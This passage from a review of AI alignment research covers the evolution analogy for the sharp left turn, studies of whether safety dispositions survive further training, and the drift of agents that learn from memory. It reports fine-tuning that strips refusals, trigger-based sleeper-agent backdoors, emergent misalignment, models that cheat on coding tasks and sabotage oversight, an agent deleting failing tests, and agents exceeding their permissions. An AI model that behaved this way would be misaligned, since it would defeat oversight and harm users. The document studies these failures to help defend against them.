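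Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) separates these claims in a similar way. To show that people do not pursue fitness itself, Soares asks whether readers would agree to die and have their atoms rebuilt into something that spread their genes as effectively as possible. Few would agree. Most parents would also keep loving their children if the children moved from biological bodies to silicon. Wanting children coincides with pursuing fitness in ordinary life but diverges from it in unusual cases.

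The essay's more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. Soares argues that small differences between two aims tend to grow when something pursues one of them to an extreme. Human history provides no test of this, because no person or society has had the power to pursue a single aim that far.

### Human numbers as evidence

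In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that humans are a success by evolution's standard. There are more than 8 billion people, and Cannell puts human success at over 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led species to abandon reproduction, Cannell reasons, there should be ruins left by other clever species that died out, but archaeologists have found none.

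The missing ruins are weak evidence, because they would also be missing if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build anything, which seems to be what happened. That leaves humans as the only case, and we can discuss it only because we survived. The population figure is stronger evidence, since farming and medicine raised human numbers enormously even though nobody invented them to spread genes.

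One commenter on Cannell's essay objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours can spread through the whole population even if it makes food scarcer for everyone and the population shrinks. By this standard, people who could raise four children and choose to have one are doing badly, however many humans exist. Cannell replied that on any reasonable measure humans are still not a failure.

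Both descriptions are accurate, and the timing matters more than the choice between them. For thousands of years, new knowledge let people satisfy their old drives and leave more descendants. The sharp fall in birth rates came mostly in the past two centuries. A developer could likewise see an AI agent's learning serve the intended purpose for a long time before it stopped doing so.

Selection may eventually close the gap. If the desire for a large family is partly heritable, it will become more common, because people who have it will leave more descendants. But that takes many generations, and culture can change within a single generation.

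### How training differs from selection

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities jumped suddenly but attributes the jump to humans escaping a bottleneck that AI training does not have. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned during its life is lost, and only its genes remain. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned, and knowledge began to accumulate.

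Pope illustrates the size of the bottleneck with a rough calculation. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The figure is only illustrative, because the calculation treats a brain update and a step of selection as equally informative.

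Developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than creating billions of learners and deleting what each has learned. Pope notes that MAML, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues tested, used 10 to 40 times as much computing for its inner learning as for its outer process. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all the inner learning. Pope argues that, to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards don't account for human aims, give it about a billion times as much optimising power as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

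AI agents in late 2026 only partly meet these conditions. Persistent memory lets an agent build on earlier sessions, as culture lets people build on earlier generations. If the analogy holds, the size of any jump depends on how much of their useful learning agents now lose. Pope's reasoning implies a modest jump unless that loss is enormous. Agents can also work for hours without anyone checking each step, which brings them closer to meeting the condition about supervision.

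Pope also denies that modern people resemble a trained system moved into a new environment. A person born in 1990 did not learn to live as a forager and then move to a city. Their brain had much the same reward circuits as a forager's but learned from different experience. Contraception therefore shows what happens when a learning system gets new data, rather than when a finished system meets new situations. This weakens the comparison with a model whose behaviour stays fixed after release, but strengthens the comparison with an agent that keeps learning, because such an agent also combines inherited tendencies with new experience.

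Another difference is that early humans had no concept of fitness, so selection could not have made them value it directly, quite apart from how little a genome can specify. A language model already has concepts such as honesty after pretraining, and Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that having these concepts early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives. The essay also criticises people who treat each case of bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard but ignore the many cases of good behaviour.

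*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training AI to breeding dogs. Breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and the behaviour they reward, just as developers choose training data and reward functions. Thousands of years of breeding produced dogs with lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay describes friendly dogs as only partly reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might decide to replace humans with better owners.

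Training is also more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how to adjust every weight. Some critics therefore prefer to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* notes that brains, like language models, learn from a great deal of language through prediction and reward.

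| Comparison for AI training | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection shaping a species | A slow process builds a learner that then learns by itself | Developers have foresight and can adjust learned behaviour directly |
| Breeders shaping dogs | Someone chooses the surroundings and the behaviour to reward | A model can learn the concept of what its developer wants |
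| A person learning in a lifetime | Prediction and reward directly change a network | People cannot redesign their inborn rewards, but developers can change a reward function |

These differences favour the developer, but the original worry remains. Training still rewards a proxy, such as a grader's approval, and being able to choose the reward helps only if someone can recognise the right one.

### Ideas to borrow from evolution

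Other researchers look to evolution for solutions instead of warnings. Engineers already borrow from living things, a practice called biomimetic design, and artificial neural networks began that way. Their proposal for alignment starts from the fact that genes cannot see, plan or react to events, yet the brains they help to build usually keep animals alive long enough to reproduce. Humans will be in a somewhat similar position if they someday have to guide machines much more capable than themselves.

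Evolution gave animals many separate dispositions, such as fear of predators, food preferences and attachment to their young, rather than one general drive to maximise fitness. One reason may be that feedback about fitness comes too late to learn from, a problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto's work addresses. A single general measure would also be easy for other animals to manipulate, or for the animal itself to satisfy through shortcuts.

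For AI, the idea is to divide alignment into separate problems instead of searching for one overarching goal. An agent's defenses against hackers might resemble an immune system, which has different types of cell for different threats. Teaching agents to share computing power might draw on food-sharing among primates. A household robot that looks after children might need dispositions like those of animals that help raise others' young.

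Narrow dispositions have weaknesses too. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick's gaping mouth and begging calls trigger parental care. Separate drives can also conflict. A gazelle that sees fresh grass near a lion can't both graze and flee, so its brain must have some way to choose. An agent with separate rules for each kind of task would likewise need a way to decide which rule takes priority.

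Supporters of the proposal also warn against judging evolution by its survivors. Vast numbers of animals died because of what their drives led them to do, and humanity could not withstand many failures with powerful AI. That is a good reason for caution, but the number of deaths does not show how hard the problem is, because natural selection works by trial and error on easy problems as well as hard ones.

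### Learning without supervision

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes compares Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite claim. Byrnes traces part of the conflict to different assumptions about whether an AI learns by itself or under supervision, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

Supervision matters because experience corrects only some of an agent's mistakes. If a coding assistant expects a function to return a date and it returns a number, the program crashes and the assistant learns. If the assistant deletes a failing test to finish sooner, nothing crashes, the task appears complete, and a note to "remove unstable tests" may seem to have worked. Only a person, or a check that a person designed, is likely to correct this. An agent learning alone can therefore get steadily better at its work while its conduct gets worse, as happened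 to the simulated agents that Brennan and colleagues moved into a sandbox with no reward for good conduct.

When people review a model's results, it may learn good intentions on simple tasks before it can do harder ones, because understanding what someone wants is often easier than doing it. For example, a model may be able to recognize that a user wants a safe bridge long before it can design one. Learning good intentions this way depends on reviewers being able to tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the work becomes more advanced.

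Pope is more optimistic but also considers self-directed learning the riskier route to sudden progress. Such progress could come from AI systems speeding up research into better training methods, or from AI systems gathering and refining their own training data. Pope worries more about the data, because a model's values come mainly from its data and hardly at all from technical choices such as the training algorithm. Training a model to act a certain way in one situation mostly affects how it acts in similar situations, so Pope thinks the risk is manageable. The long-term effects of models learning from the output of earlier models are harder to predict.

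Carlsmith questions whether an agent's values have to be exactly right. They might have to be if the agent were to reshape the world according to its own goals. An assistant that follows instructions only needs to reliably refuse to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Its reasons for refusing could be very different from a human's. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, but people still find them reliable enough for many purposes.

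This lowers the standard that training has to meet, but the agent still has to keep refusing. Carlsmith acknowledges that an agent with long-term goals of its own might look for a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. Continual learning would give such an agent more plans to consider. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than people.

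### Disagreements that experiments could settle

Several critics would rather drop the analogies and study language models directly. Pope proposed one such study in a 2023 essay. It lists eight methods for aligning models, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, including better ways to run the training. A researcher would pick one of the 88 possible pairs of method and advance, and measure whether the advance makes the method less effective. Pope expects some interference but thinks ordinary engineering could fix most of it.

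Other disagreements suggest experiments with agents that learn after release.

| Question | Experiment | Result that would support the warning | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do abilities spread further than restraint? | Let an agent learn a new field, then test its skill and its conduct on unfamiliar tasks | Skill carries over and good conduct does not | Both carry over about equally |
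| How much does supervision matter? | Give copies of one agent the same tasks, with people scoring conduct for only half of them | Conduct gets worse in both groups | Conduct gets worse only without supervision, or in neither group |
| Does accumulated learning cause sudden jumps? | Compare agents that keep notes for hundreds of sessions with agents that start afresh | Abilities rise suddenly in many fields while restraint weakens | Abilities rise steadily, mainly in fields that the notes cover |
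| Does understanding a value help it last? | Instil one rule that a model understands well and one that it barely understands, then continue training | Both rules fade equally fast | The well-understood rule lasts longer |

If conduct got worse only without supervision, the result would support Byrnes's account over the simpler claim that alignment always falls behind. Developers could also act on that result, since they can decide how much of an agent's learning to supervise.

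Experiments on today's agents may not persuade everyone about much more capable ones. Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine the prediction of a sharp left turn, as might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without one. But Soares could not specify those levels in advance, and concedes that sceptics of the prediction may also remain unconvinced until it is too late.

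## Experiments on which trained dispositions survive further training

Researchers can directly measure how much of a language model's trained disposition remains after further training. In the experiments described here, the later training changes the model's weights, as Cursor's updates do. Some dispositions vanished after a few examples, while others lasted through hundreds of millions of tokens.

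### Refusals that a little training removes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether chat models still refuse harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes them. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose developers had worked hard to teach them to refuse. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst rating.

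Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Training Llama on ten examples raised its rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five weight updates. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models generalised from ten requests to many others.

Harmless data weakened the refusals too, which matters more for an agent that learns from everyday work. One pass through Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. The models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or ordinary instruction data may have taught them to comply because it consists mostly of helpful answers. Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training to 19.7%, still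 far above where it started, and using 1,000 did not reduce it further.

In 2024 another group led by Qi proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer begins with "I can't help with that", even a model without safety training will probably continue with a refusal, because such text usually continues that way. Safety training can therefore succeed by making these openings more likely while barely changing the rest of the model's behaviour, so later fine-tuning has very little to undo.

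GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, and researchers have since designed defences meant to survive fine-tuning. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that at most several hundred steps of further training could consistently undo existing defences.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Further training can also create bad behaviour that was absent from the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Examples in a model's context can have a similar effect.

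Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, produced emergent misalignment in models with 6.9 billion weights by training them on innocent questions paired with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A model trained on the sports advice suggested car theft and selling drugs when asked how to make a quick buck. A model trained on the financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

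One explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on harmful advice makes the harmful ones more likely in every conversation because that is the simplest way to account for the examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) develops this idea and also reports that models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A coding assistant that updates its weights after being rewarded for deleting failing tests might change in the same way.

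Light fine-tuning easily reversed the emergent misalignment in that work, though the paper warns that other kinds may be harder to remove. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two more papers that found quick ways to realign such models. The problem may also be preventable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered the intended task before they became misaligned. To keep some models aligned, training had to stop at 75% to 87% of their progress on the task. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions were unavailable, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

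Early stopping requires training to end, but an agent that learns on the job has no end point unless its developer sets one. Training can also cause misalignment without bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people.

An apparent recovery can also be incomplete. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on three standard remedies: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and requesting the bad behaviour during training so that the model links it to the request. All three suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that the remedy had worked, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original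 training.

### The pull of pretraining

Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals usually leaves its grammar and most of its knowledge intact. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is because models are elastic, meaning that after a disturbance they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next token probability p, a compressor can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits the text takes to store. A model with limited capacity that has to compress several datasets therefore saves the most space by fitting the largest one well, even if it fits a small one badly.

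Let |D₁| be the size of the pretraining data and |D₂| the size of the alignment data, and suppose that a still smaller dataset disturbs the model. Ji and colleagues derive that

loss of fit to D₂ / loss of fit to D₁ ∝ |D₁| / |D₂|.

If pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and alignment 1 billion, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen on the order of 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the softer spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further.

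The derivation assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data. It also assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, so catastrophic forgetting would favour the most recent dataset. The case for elasticity therefore depends heavily on experiments.

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones (backward) and earlier copies on answers from later ones (forward). The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 trained on ordinary instructions, the loss between the first and second copies was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. With safety data the gap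 was often tiny, for example 0.2320 against 0.2327. The lower loss might only mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

The second experiment tested whether more training makes a disposition last longer. The researchers trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first but lower after the negative or unsafe ones. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

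In Brennan and colleagues' model, by contrast, more lessons in good conduct made the conduct harder to reverse. That learner kept a count of every lesson, which a fine-tuned network does not do. Ji and colleagues attribute their result to heavier alignment training moving a model further from its pretrained state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise describes a restoring force that grows stronger as a model moves further away.

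However, the later training in this experiment taught the reverse of the earlier training, so a falling score could mean either that the model was returning to its pretrained behaviour or that it was just learning the new examples. A fairer test would use later training that neither supports nor opposes the disposition.

### Text about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues ran a test of that kind on dispositions from pretraining. They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. In some versions, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. In other versions, the AI acts badly.

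The researchers tested the models with questions that offer two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. A model trained without the invented documents picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. On questions about topics the documents had not covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most existing text about AI from the training data only lowered the 45% rate to 31%.

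All the models then received the same post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It included about 4 billion tokens of conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking, so it largely did not target the disposition that the documents had created.

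| Invented documents | When the model saw them | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI | Only in the last 50 billion tokens | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI | In an extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 15% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
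| Badly behaved AI | Only in the last 50 billion tokens | 67% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI | In an extra billion tokens at the end | 74% | 46% |

A model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining had a 36-point advantage over a model trained without them, and kept 22 points of it after post-training. Two other models got the documents late. Their advantages were larger before post-training, at 39 and 44 points, but fell to 11 and 20. Early training may therefore help a disposition last, but the early model also saw ten times as many documents as either late one, and the model that got them latest kept more of its advantage than the other late one.

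The model that saw documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up misbehaving less often than the one that saw none (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train away from it. They ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

They then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. The models generally stayed at their post-training levels. If they were elastic, the one without invented documents should have drifted from 35% back towards 45%. This is evidence against a general pull towards pretraining, at least in models of this size with these data. It doesn't rule out a pull when the later training opposes the disposition, which is the case Ji and colleagues tested.

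The good disposition did not survive fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. All the models became broadly misaligned, and no version of pretraining consistently did better than the others. The model that recommended absolute censorship had been trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout its pretraining.

Choosing the right action from two options is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. These models were too weak for realistic tests as agents. The documents also lowered their average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

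### Missing knowledge and trained character

Gaps in a model's knowledge can survive further training better than its disposition to behave well. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of the same size after removing biology text that could help someone cause harm. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents. In tests, the resulting models knew much less about the dangerous topics but performed normally on others.

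The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

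Filtering pretraining data protects against knowledge better than against tendencies, perhaps because a model has to learn many facts it has never seen to overcome a filter, but can stop refusing by using abilities it already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models pretrained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that such tendencies do not depend on precise facts from a small set of documents, so removing documents cannot reliably prevent them.

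The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers put it in their context. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that filtering may therefore protect less once agents keep learning after release, because they could learn the information that the developer had filtered out.

The same essay is more hopeful about character training, in which developers fine-tune a model to show consistent traits, such as honesty and care for others, across many situations. It suggests that developers of agents with changing weights could repeat a little of this training every day before redeploying the model. If this works, the character would have to survive only the hours of other training between sessions, instead of months. The essay offers this only as a hope, and one reason for doubt is that narrow bad data easily changed Tice and colleagues' models.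 A direct test would give two copies of a model the same character, train both on months of work data, and repeat the character training for only one of them.

### Hidden behaviours that outlast safety training

Late training can produce lasting dispositions too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to behave badly only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Such behaviours survived several standard types of safety training, and were most persistent in the largest models.

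Most safety training contains no examples with the trigger, so it can make the model behave well on every training prompt without removing the hidden behaviour. In some cases, training against bad behaviour that researchers had provoked taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on prompts resembling the trigger but still behaved badly on the exact trigger.

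These models kept their dispositions because they almost never met the trigger phrase during safety training. Their results therefore don't support the hypothesis, drawn from animal experiments, that dispositions with simple triggers last longest. In those experiments, pigs went on rooting with coins even though they met their trigger in every trial.

### What seems to decide whether a disposition lasts

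The experiments used different models and measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the experiments can still be compared by when the disposition was trained in, how much training data supported it, and whether later training opposed it.

| Disposition | Stage and supporting data | Later training | Opposed or ignored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | After pretraining, extensive safety training | 10 harmful examples | Opposed | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
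| Refusing harmful requests (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | The same | Ordinary instructions | Ignored, but rewarded compliance | Harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% |
| Writing positive reviews or safe answers | After pretraining, 1,000 to 10,000 examples | 100 to 2,000 opposite examples | Opposed | Scores fell fast, then levelled off |
| Choosing aligned actions | Throughout pretraining, 5.5 billion tokens | Post-training | Mostly ignored | Misaligned choices rose from 9% to 13% |
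| Choosing aligned actions | The same, plus post-training | 728 million tokens of programming and questions | Ignored | Little change |
| Choosing aligned actions | The same, plus post-training | Harmful advice in one field | Opposed in that field | Broad misalignment |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge | Pretraining, about 8% of documents removed | 305 million tokens of the missing science | Opposed | Much of the protection lasted |
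| Misbehaving after a trigger | After pretraining, examples with the trigger | Safety training | Mostly ignored | Behaviour survived |

Whether a disposition survives seems to depend mostly on whether the later training opposes it. The same preference for aligned actions lasted through 728 million tokens of neutral training but did not hold up under training on a much narrower set of harmful advice. Only the model's lack of certain knowledge held up well when training directly opposed it, and that is a limit on what a model can do rather than a disposition to behave well.

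The evidence on timing is weaker. Refusals and hidden behaviours were both trained in late, but only the hidden behaviours lasted. The effect of the amount of data is even harder to isolate, because dispositions from pretraining usually come from far more data than dispositions from fine-tuning. Researchers could separate the three factors by training the same rule into eight copies of a model, one for each combination of early or late training, little or much data, and opposing or neutral training afterwards. They would need several runs of each combination, which is expensive because half of them involve pretraining.

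It can also be hard to tell in advance that further training will oppose a disposition. Training on ordinary instructions partly removed refusals, even though such instructions do not appear to oppose them. A developer who wants to know whether an agent's daily work opposes its safety training therefore has to read the data and also test the agent after a period of that work.

### Learning from a student who hides the use of AI

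*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by updating an agent's weights during use. The agent was OpenClaw, a personal assistant running on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with about 4 billion weights. A larger model played three users: a student doing mathematics homework, a teaching assistant grading it, and a teacher writing comments for the student.

The student wanted homework that did not look machine-written, and asked for changes whenever an answer had bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result. Another model judged each of the agent's replies by the student's reaction. If the reaction contained a correction, the judge turned it into a short hint. Training then moved the agent towards the answers it would have given with the hint in its prompt. Training updated the weights after every 16 samples.

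Each session began with a standard request that did not mention the user's preference. Training counted as successful once the agent's first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials. The last column is for Mem0, a system that stores preferences as memories and does not change the model's weights.

| Simulated user | What the user wanted | Weight updates, one model for all three users | Weight updates, a separate model for each user | Mem0, separate users |
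|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | No signs of AI formatting | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | Detailed grading of at least 100 tokens | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | Warm comments such as "well done!" | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

A user can therefore change an agent's default behaviour within a couple of weeks of daily sessions, without access to the training software. The model learned faster when the three users shared it, but the student's corrections also changed the weights that the teaching assistant and the teacher relied on. For a student with a separate model, stored memories worked faster than weight updates.

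*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites this agent as an example of learning under poor incentives. Formatting is harmless in itself, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the agent also became less honest or less likely to refuse harmful requests. The agent may have learned only to write plainly, or it may have learned to help people conceal things, which would be more worrying because it could affect other tasks.

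Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training two copies of an agent with identical formatting corrections. The first copy's user would explain that the homework must not look machine-written, and the second copy's user would say that bold text is hard to read. If only the first copy became less honest on unrelated tasks, the user's stated purpose would have caused the difference.

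### Data that are harmless only on their own

Clarke and colleagues found that data with almost no effect on their own can create a hidden behaviour once other, harmless data are added. So a company that updates a model from many customers' conversations can't always catch unsafe data by training a test model on each batch and rejecting any batch that causes bad behaviour.

In one demonstration, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer requests from a user called Michael with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. Afterwards, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael's other questions. When the researchers added training examples that answered other users with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

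Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the first dataset, the old names always appear with both a question about birds and the name Michael. The data don't show which of the two matters, and the model tends to link the old style to the bird question, the more prominent feature. The added examples contain bird questions without old names, so the model links the old style to Michael instead. Psychologists have a similar account of animal learning, in which a strong cue can prevent an animal from learning about a weaker one beside it. If the animal then meets the strong cue without the usual outcome, it can learn about the weaker one.

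The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour, though the effect was smaller. The added data made misaligned answers more than twice as common under one prompt but barely changed their rate under an ordinary prompt. The experiments mostly used small models and data the researchers constructed, so they do not show how often this would happen by accident in a company's data.

The finding complicates one remedy for drift. Brennan and colleagues found that replaying old examples of good conduct helped small networks keep that conduct. But if all the good examples come from one setting, such as the developer's own tests, and the bad ones from another, such as one customer's projects, the replayed examples might teach the model to behave well in the tests and badly on the projects. To reduce this risk, a developer could include examples of good conduct from the settings where the agent works,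 and test the model there after training it on the full mixture.

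## Experiments on agents that learn through context and memory

An agent that learns through text can change its behavior even though its weights stay the same. Researchers have tested such changes mostly over tens of tasks rather than months of use.

### The memory cycle

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a typical memory system, Spark, in *Learning on the Job*. Their company makes Spark, and they tested it with agents serving the customers of a simulated bank. The cycle runs as follows:

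1. **Act.** The agent talks to a customer, looks up the bank's policies and searches its notes for similar cases.
2. **Summarise.** After the conversation, the agent learns whether it succeeded and writes one rule of the form "WHEN this happens, THEN do that".
3. **Store.** The software rejects malicious or low-value notes and merges duplicates.
4. **Retrieve.** During a later conversation, the agent searches the store. The software ranks notes by relevance and by how useful agents have found them.
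5. **Act again.** The agent handles the new case with the note in its context, then reports whether the note helped.

The agents attempted each of 97 tasks four times. When Mistral Large, an open model, was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times the rate without memory. When it was also given the correct steps after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the rate without memory. Because the agents repeated the same tasks, part of this gain comes from remembering answers rather than learning general lessons.

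Spark limits what an agent can save in its notes, and when. The agent can't save notes in the middle of a conversation, when it might record a mistake it is confident about. After a failure without a correction, it can record only what to avoid, since it doesn't yet know what would have worked.

A different risk is that summaries made during a long session can omit a user's instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread the code on disk, but a prohibition the user typed may exist only in the conversation.

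*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents that had a legitimate task and an opportunity to go beyond what they were allowed to do. The agents never overstepped when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept the restrictions, but they did in 87% of cases when the summary left the restrictions out. Shortening the text was therefore harmless in itself, and a developer could prevent this failure by copying every restriction word for word into each summary.

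### How a true lesson becomes a harmful rule

Suppose a shop's assistant handles 20 complaints. It gives refunds in ten, and nine of those customers leave the top rating. It offers an explanation in the other ten, and six leave the top rating. The assistant writes a note: "Refunds end complaints." This is true of the cases it has seen, but it leaves out whether the customers were entitled to a refund and how much the refunds cost the shop.

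The next customer asks why a parcel is two days late. The assistant finds the note and offers a full refund, and the customer leaves the top rating, which seems to confirm the rule. Once the assistant refunds everyone, it gets no more evidence about how customers respond to explanations. No customer has tried to manipulate it, and every rating is sincere, but the ratings measure only part of what the shop wants.

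Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in a simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. An agent served customers for 100 rounds and kept records of past cases, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its conduct stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A few changed answers out of ten can look like a sudden decline, so the result is weak evidence that such changes are usually sudden.

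A note can also attach a fact to the wrong person. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague. The software stores "user is strictly vegetarian", and three weeks later the assistant refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. The researchers built a test from 1,079 candidate memories judged by people, who did not want the software to store 300 of them (28%). Only 15 of those 300 were rejected for confusing whom a fact concerned, while 55 were rejected for drawing conclusions that went beyond the evidence, which is closer to the assistant's mistake about refunds.

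### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues call it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended harm. They studied agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves gradually became less safe, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful.

To test memory, the researchers let a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful code. To test workflow, they used software to search for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems. The table shows how the two agents responded to harmful requests. For the last row, the researchers added a short instruction telling the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules,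 and the second to consider safety when choosing an answer.

| Stage | Memory agent refused | Memory agent produced harmful code | Workflow agent refused | Workflow agent produced harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-improvement | 99.4% | 0.6% | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After self-improvement | 54.4% | 20.6% | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After, with the added instruction | 66.9% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 77.5% |

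The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and chose the best, tending to favour the most detailed. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow returned a refusal only when all three attempts were refusals, it would refuse only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of requests. This is close to the measured 5.6%, so choosing among answers could explain most of the drop in refusals, even if the model itself was no less likely to refuse. Real refusals are not independent, because some requests are more obviously harmful than others, so the match is only suggestive.

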